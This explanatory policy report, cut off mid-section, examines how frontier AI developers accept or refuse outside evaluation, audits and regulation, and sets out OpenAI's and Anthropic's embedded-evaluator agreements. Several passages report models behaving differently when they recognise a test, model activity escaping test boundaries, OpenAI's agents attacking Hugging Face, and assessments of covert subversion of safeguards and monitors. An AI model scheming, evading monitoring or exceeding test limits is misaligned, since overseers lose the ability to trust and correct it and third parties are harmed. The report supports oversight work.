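# When AI developers refuse external oversight: what outsiders can do, and with what right

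## What it means for an AI developer to refuse oversight

External oversight of an AI developer means any examination of its models and practices, or any authority over them, by people the developer does not control. Examples include a government laboratory that tests a chatbot for knowledge of weapons and a regulator that can fine the chatbot's maker. The developers discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies keep most of their best models on their own servers, so an outsider usually needs their cooperation to examine more than the public product. Some companies refuse to cooperate, or do so only on terms that let the outsider learn little.

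### Who the outsiders are

Regulators are the outsiders with legal powers. In the European Union, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The office asks whether a company has met its legal duties to document its model, have a policy for obeying copyright law and, if the model is among the most advanced, manage its large-scale risks.

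Government testing institutes have technical staff but mostly lack such powers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025. Both institutes examine how a model could be misused, for instance whether it could help someone break into a computer network.

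Private organisations do similar work, often at a developer's invitation. Hurel and colleagues list several. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing.

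Academic researchers and civil society groups usually have the least access to the model. Most have only the public product and whatever the company has chosen to publish. They often study questions that developers neglect, such as how well a model serves people far from where it was built. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve such projects on African languages, institutions and users.

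### Evaluation, audit, inspection and regulation

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives no meaningful help with cyberattacks, and that company rules forbid any release until a safety team has approved it. An evaluation would measure the model's skill at cyberattacks. Verification would determine whether a particular statement is true, such as a claim that the safety team approved the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as a combination of the two, in which outsiders use non-public information to verify the company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against a standard.

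Inspection ordinarily means that officials examine something for themselves, under a power that doesn't require an invitation. Regulation is broader still. It means making and enforcing rules, with or without evaluations, audits or inspections. The difference matters when a company refuses oversight, because the people who know about a model are often not the people with power over it. An evaluator may conclude that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop its release, and a regulator that could stop it may never have seen the model.

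### How much an outsider may see

The conclusions of any oversight exercise depend on access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels.

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its answers, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before answering. This is enough to find out whether the model will write working attack code when a competent tester asks for it. Black-box access is a poor way to detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, because the tester would have to guess the trigger and cannot try every possible input.

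Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. The evaluator may see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, or may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. The evaluator can then test whether a little retraining would bring out a dangerous ability that the model's refusals had hidden. Grey-box access does not let the evaluator determine which internal state produced a behaviour, because that requires changing the internal states and watching the effect.

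White-box access lets an evaluator read and alter the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, and retrain the model towards any goal. These methods sometimes uncover abilities that prompting misses. But an outsider with complete access to one model still cannot tell whether the company runs a second, more dangerous model in-house.

Charnock and colleagues consider information about the model and time to test it separately from depth of access, because an evaluator with deep access and five days may achieve less than one with shallow access and a month. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build the supporting software or rerun what failed. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week.

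Answering the question about the second model requires an audit of the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much trust such an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors see | What they can catch | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to one system in several versions; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to elicit; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
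| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; safety files and decision records; staff across several teams | Negligence; results that the company picked because they looked good | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
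| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that even well-funded designers have not foreseen |

The costs are loose guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 already achievable, AAL-3 very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits. The scheme is still useful for thinking about refusal because it shows what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1 the auditor trusts nearly everything the company says about itself, so a developer can submit to an audit and disclose very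 little.

Brundage and colleagues also say that an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as auditing standards in other fields already provide. If a company never engages an auditor, there is no one to draw that inference.

### Five forms of refusal

Refusals differ in what they leave outsiders to work with.

A developer may decline to sign a code, which is a promise about future conduct, but it still has to obey any law that applies.

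A developer may withhold a model from testers, so outsiders have to wait for the public release, by which time any harm may have begun. The decision is not always the developer's own. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

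A developer may grant access on terms that limit what the testers can find. This form of refusal is the hardest to recognise, since the company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model. The terms may cap the number of queries, shorten the testing time, keep the safety filters switched on or give the company a say over publication. Charnock and colleagues mention a subtler case, in which OpenAI gave METR only an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, rather than the results themselves. Every tester works under some limits, and not all of them amount to refusal. A fair test is whether the limits could have decided the outcome. If testers would have missed a dangerous ability under the agreed terms, a clean report is little evidence that the model lacks it.

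Adan and colleagues set a stricter standard, calling an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat the tests, and can sustain the work over time. Kenya's AI institute shows how a participant can fall short of this standard. In a 2025 joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, Kenyan staff built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record contains no instance of Kenya running a model. Kenya depended on better-equipped partners, but no developer refused it anything. When the better-equipped party is the company under test, evaluators depend on it in the same way, and the company has a reason to take advantage of that dependence.

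A developer may deny that a regulator has jurisdiction over it, for example because it has no office in the country or because its product falls outside the statute. The developer is then disputing the regulator's authority, and may never address what the regulator asked for. If the developer is right about the law, the regulator had no right to make the request.

Finally, a developer may sue to strike down or narrow a law that would require it to publish information. This is the most open of the five forms of refusal, because the company states its reasons in public, its opponents answer them, and a judge decides the case.

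### Meta and the EU Code of Practice

The best-documented refusal to sign a code is Meta's refusal to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code, in consultation with companies and others, to help developers show that they meet the AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few that make the most advanced ones. The Code commits signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and treats 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not specify what appropriate access is.

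In February 2025, while the Code was still a draft, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it would impose "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements" (Nover, *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*). Google's Kent Walker called the draft a step in the wrong direction. The Commission published the finished Code on 10 July 2025, and on 18 July Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign.

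He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. In a part of the post reproduced by TipRanks, a financial news site, he also cited a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Bosch, Siemens, SAP and Airbus, which asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Kroet reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that he said Meta shared those firms' fear that the over-reach would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that hoped to build on them.

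Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so his complaint is hard to check. It is also an odd complaint about a voluntary code, since measures that go further than the Act bind only the companies that sign, and a company that dislikes the terms would normally decline. The complaint is stronger if declining puts a company at a disadvantage. Kroet reported that signatories could expect more legal certainty and that other companies would face more inspections. A company in Meta's position could reasonably see this as pressure to sign, even though the Commission calls the Code voluntary.

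Other developers had similar misgivings but made different choices. Google signed the whole Code, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage model development in Europe. A signature therefore shows that a company preferred joining the Code to staying out, but it is weak evidence of what the company thinks about the rules.

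xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. What xAI accepted was the chapter on managing the gravest risks, where one might have expected the most resistance to outsiders. What it turned down was the paperwork on its models and the rules on copyright.

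The European Commission's first list of signatories, released on 1 August 2025, named some 26 companies (Kroet, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 full signatories. By September 2026 the list in its *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had shrunk to 21, because eight organisations were no longer on it and one had joined. None of the eight was a frontier developer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained, and xAI still had its partial signature. Meta was still absent, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their absence has attracted much less comment than Meta's, perhaps because they did not announce a refusal, as Meta did on LinkedIn.

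Meta does not reject every European code. In July 2026 it agreed to sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of labelling work that Meta began in February 2024. The commitment is close to Meta's existing practice, and the company has not reversed its decision on the Code for general-purpose models.

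### Why developers refuse

Developers' practical reasons for refusing deserve consideration apart from the rhetoric, starting with trade secrets. Deep access can expose how a company selects its training data or designs its models, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Researchers have shown that the word probabilities revealed by grey-box access can be enough to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

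Security is a related worry with higher stakes. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model without the safeguards on the company's servers. Hurel and colleagues list seven categories of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some from the developers, and Google supported the project. That is a reason to read the severity ratings with some care, but the danger is real. Brundage and colleagues, who want much more access, note that at least two frontier developers have already lost AI-related intellectual property to theft.

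Outside testing can also cause delay. A month of it takes staff time and may hold up a release, and the model may change so much in that time that the testers are studying a version nobody will use. When only some companies accept this burden, the careful ones are at a disadvantage to their rivals. Legal uncertainty beyond Kaplan's complaint about the Code adds to the hesitation. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls may prevent a company from showing certain information to foreign nationals.

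Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the problems of security and staff time with methods from other industries: on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, and interfaces that let an evaluator study a model without its weights leaving the company. They add that developers often accept outside assessment when no law requires it, and they take this as a sign that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks. That inference seems too quick, because the developers who volunteered mostly granted narrow access for short periods, which is weak evidence of how they would weigh a white-box examination lasting several months. Some of the proposed technical protections are also immature. Anthropic and the UK institute have tested a system for evaluations in which each side's secrets stay hidden from the other, but only on small models that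 were not in commercial use.

The reasons also justify some refusals better than others. The risk of losing the weights is a reason not to hand them over, but hardly a reason to stop a government institute from prompting a finished model a month before its public release. Trade secrecy is a better argument against publication than against disclosure to an auditor who faces penalties for leaking. Legal uncertainty may excuse a company for not signing a code, but it has little bearing on whether the company should answer an evaluator's question about how a test was run.

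### What outsiders can do, and what they may rightly do

A refusal raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether outsiders have the legal power, money, technical skill or public influence to obtain what the developer withholds, or to learn it some other way. The second is about legitimacy, which means having the right to exercise power over others, not just the ability.

An outsider can have the ability to examine a model without the right to do so, or the right without the ability. The UK institute has the skill to test a frontier model, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that it receives models before release under voluntary agreements. Its skill does not entitle it to a model that a developer withholds. An intruder with a stolen password could examine the same model without any right to do so. A regulator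 may have a clear legal right to a company's safety records but too few specialists to understand them.

Kaplan challenged the Code's legitimacy when he said that it exceeds the AI Act, meaning that its drafters had asked for more than Europe's legislators had authorised. Whether he was right does not depend on whether the Commission can make Meta comply. Meta's duties under the Act, however, come from legislation and apply whether or not it signs the Code.

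## The case for oversight by agreement

Most outsiders who have examined a frontier model in any depth did so because its developer agreed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to enter voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes, and private evaluators such as METR often work under similar arrangements. Under consent-based oversight, an examination takes place only if the developer agrees to it and its terms. The case for it is mainly practical, because outsiders learn more from a company that helps them than from one that resists.

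### What a willing developer can provide

A model's developers know things about it that an outsider could not work out from the finished product. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of replication, in which an assessor reruns a developer's test to see whether the result holds. The assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. Small changes in wording or settings can alter a result, so without the records, an assessor who gets a different score may be unable to tell whether the company misreported its score or the two tests differed.

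Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by retraining it for biological or cyber attacks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such work, so OpenAI did the retraining itself and spent several weeks taking outside assessors through its methods and results. It changed the experiment in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. A court order might have produced the results, but it probably would not have led OpenAI to discuss the experiment with assessors for weeks.

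Candid staff are also valuable, as critics of the current arrangements agree. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots." Employees who fear that their answers will lead to a fine may not mention problems that an inspector doesn't know to ask about.

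Cooperation also makes testing safer. Evaluators who want to measure a model's full hacking ability often lower its safeguards first. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of the test. The developer and evaluator need to plan containment together, which is hard if they are in a legal dispute.

### Speed, immature methods and trust

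Agreements can take effect quickly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's organisation with access to its internal systems. Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access by 15 October, and OpenAI signed its own agreements a month later. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024 but published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models only in July 2025. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of agreements, because each of these binds only one developer, while a law applies to every developer in its scope.

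Supporters also argue that the science is too young for fixed rules. The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier capability evaluations lack technical standards and that few outside organisations can do them well. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models may easily recognise a test environment as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation. OpenAI's researchers also found that models which often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised them, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching. The tests were still useful for comparing models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, similarly concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research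 were getting harder to measure.

If a statute required one of these tests, models might pass it within a year or two because they recognised it, and evaluators would still have to run it. The parties to an agreement can change the test for each new model. This is a good argument against prescribing particular tests in law, but a weaker one against a law that requires an outside audit and lets the auditor choose the methods.

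The last part of the case is that trust grows as developers and reviewers work together. METR's work with Anthropic is the best example. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single internal document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR had taken on that review before Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, which gives METR much more access and Anthropic no veto.

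OpenAI has also loosened its terms. In November 2025 it required assessors to get its approval before publishing. By October 2026 it had told Reuters that it did not seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports.

Growing trust is only one possible explanation. In July 2026, between those two dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident put both developers under much more public and political pressure. The sequence of events would look much the same if the companies had only become more worried about their critics.

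### How an evaluation agreement works

The parties first agree on scope, meaning the models, claims and period that the assessor will examine. A narrow scope can decide the outcome before any testing starts. If an assessor agrees only to check a developer's existing tests, it may find errors in them but miss a danger that none of them covers.

The agreement also settles which versions of the model the assessor may use, which records it may read and which staff it may question. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave some testers versions with fewer safeguards and let several read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Physical access can be strictly controlled. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's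 AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

The confidentiality clause can cover more than the developer's secrets. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The excerpts define confidential information to include the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which it covers for as long as they remain trade secrets. The same excerpt lets the assessor disclose information when a law or court order requires it.

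A developer with a right to approve publication can stop a whole report, while one with only a right to redact can remove passages. The effect of redaction on readers depends on whether the assessor may tell them that something is missing. According to CNA, OpenAI received a 61-page report after the summer review while the public got a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it.

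OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and tokens, the units of text by which developers measure use. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore depends on the developer for something it needs.

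Exit terms are the least visible part of these agreements. Most engagements end on an agreed date, and OpenAI's published excerpts do not cover what happens if one side leaves early. An assessor that left early would presumably still be bound by confidentiality and might have little it could publish. A developer that ended the work early would not get the assessor's report, which might have been unfavorable.

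### OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Transluce is a research laboratory that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, has published a detailed account of the terms.

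All four may publish their findings after OpenAI has redacted confidential information, though the specific terms vary a good deal. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

| Assessor | What it examines | Who picks the staff it interviews | Redaction and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
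| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not specified in OpenAI's description of the work | General rule |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of alignment after the main training | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance | General rule; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Not specified in OpenAI's description of the work | General rule; Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work proceeds |

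Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not tried to in internal use, and that the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo will see the rewards and reasoning traces from training runs and may question intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or raises security or intellectual property concerns.

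The rules for conversations with employees are tighter. If someone who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, for example, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account.

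METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Its access includes versions of the model saved during the run, samples of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company. A second, broader METR assessment would examine OpenAI's monitoring, but it depends on further talks about its scope.

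Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks in early 2027 with wider access, including information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

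### The September pledge and METR's October proposal

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The November terms give them much less. Employees can talk to colleagues without permission and read the company's internal Slack messages, but none of the assessors has access to Slack. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as an embedded evaluator's main job.

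Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him, which may affect his judgement of its motives, but the gap he describes is plain from the published terms. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

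METR's October proposals are more specific than Altman's phrase and so easier to compare with the agreements. On 14 October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mother Jones quotes a further recommendation that evaluators should "ideally" have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

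OpenAI's terms come closest to this on openness, at least for Apollo, which is allowed to describe the effect of redactions and report a refused attestation. They partly meet it on code and data, since assessors receive source code and training data when OpenAI accepts that their work needs them. They are furthest from it on interviews, because an approved list and a duty to involve the company are hard to reconcile with a private conversation.

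### Anthropic's embedded evaluators and other developers' plans

Anthropic has gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions to people who can't.

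Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, again relaying TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank cannot choose its supervisor or remove the inspectors.

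Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators. Those at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and may publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge publicly. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and much deeper access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest level and is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in early talks.

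Anthropic described its redaction rights over METR's work as narrow, but the first major report to follow suggests they may be wider in practice. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers this and state which conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

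Other developers have shared information with METR in less intensive ways. xAI has provided access and tokens. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that included only the non-public information the companies had approved for release. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, independent of new model releases. The clearest public commitment about future plans at Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI is the one they made at the White House.

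### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for artificial intelligence). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a two-page voluntary document with four commitments.

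Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls for itself. An independent committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and receive reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

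The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the Accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, so supporters of legislation could treat it as a trial run.

On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies to set dates. According to the White House's summary, reported by CNA, each company has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a softer promise about the board committee, which they "will aim" to have meet by that same day to review compliance.

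CNA's account of the meeting mentions no company that had already met or declined a milestone, and the first deadline was then four weeks away. OpenAI and Anthropic have the best case for being close to meeting one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic mentioned the Accord when it announced METR's access. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring would directly test one of the company's controls, if the two agree on its scope. Goodfire's help with debugging would fit the commitment only loosely. A company that missed a deadline would break a public promise, but the Accord provides no penalty.

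### Who sets the terms?

Critics of consent-based oversight object that a party who can withdraw consent can set the terms. If talks between an evaluator and a developer fail, the evaluator loses its access, and the developer loses a report that it may be able to get from a less demanding evaluator. Both sides know this when they negotiate. Mikita Balesni, another of the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired, recalled seeing outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and wondering why they had to, when Altman had already promised much more.

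Reuters found signs of the same imbalance. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, its report in The Indian Express, says that as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. The companies also choose their evaluators. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that OpenAI could not give each assessor different terms if the investigation were truly independent.

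A developer can also give one outsider access and refuse another. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute in September 2026. Five weeks later, the company announced METR's access. The refusal may not have been entirely Anthropic's choice, given the Trump administration's request that Business Standard reported the same month. Either way, the institute could not require Anthropic to submit the model.

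Supporters of agreements reply that developers also lose something by imposing bad terms. A company wants an outside report because other people will believe it, but they will do so only if the evaluator has a reputation for independence. The few organisations with both that reputation and the necessary skill therefore have some bargaining power. An evaluator that is allowed to disclose redactions can also make a developer's restrictions public, and the developer will need evaluators again for its next model. METR can also test some released models without the developer's help, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

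Events in October lend some support to this reply. Amodei had said publicly that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", so insisting on the opposite would have embarrassed Anthropic. By 8 October its talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

However, concern for its reputation restrains a company only where outsiders can see what it does. Readers of METR and Redwood's summary of their summer review could not judge OpenAI's redactions, because the evaluators were not free to disclose them. Repeated dealings also put pressure on the evaluator, which may soften a report to be invited back. And a company with a finding that could stop a major release may decide that hiding it is worth a quarrel with its evaluators and the damage to its reputation.

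## The case for leaving developers alone

An agreement leaves the developer free to refuse, and some people think governments should accept the refusal. Non-intervention is the view that outsiders should rely on markets and ordinary law rather than impose oversight before harm occurs. Victims could still sue developers, prosecutors could still charge them, and customers could still leave, but developers would not have to satisfy an official or an auditor first.

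### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this principle "permissionless innovation", also the title of one of his books. In the institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he describes it as "freedom as applied to technological innovation". He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" approach in which innovators need approval first. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with particular abuses.

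In testimony to a US House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) called the American approach to technology "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first". He said European rules treat entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" of some future crime. His main historical example is the internet, which Congress left largely unregulated in the 1990s and which American companies came to dominate. The internet did thrive under light rules, but few of its early products could have caused a disaster before anyone had time to pass a law. Supporters of AI oversight worry that AI could cause a disaster that quickly.

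### The Trump administration's stance

On 14 September 2026, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for more safeguards, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reports that this was his third rejection of such calls in three days. Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*. On 29 September, the day of the White House Accord, he promised to "never stifle" the technology. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports that he believes the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation.

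Vice President JD Vance focused on the companies' motives. Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), an opinion piece critical of him, quotes him as feeling "a little bit weird" about companies that beg the government to regulate them. He suggested the request might be a "Trojan Horse". Later that week he told developers, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." But his position was milder than Trump's. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reports that he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China.

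The administration's conduct three months earlier is hard to reconcile with either man's remarks. On 12 June it used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply. The administration opposes published rules more consistently than it opposes intervention. Thierer and Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, condemned the order in *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control. They compared it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk without saying why. Londoño (2026) made a similar complaint for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. On the left, the Center for American Progress called the administration's practice a "de facto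 AI model licensing system" and asked for judicial review.

### What the sceptics would accept

Opponents of regulation differ a good deal in how much oversight they would allow.

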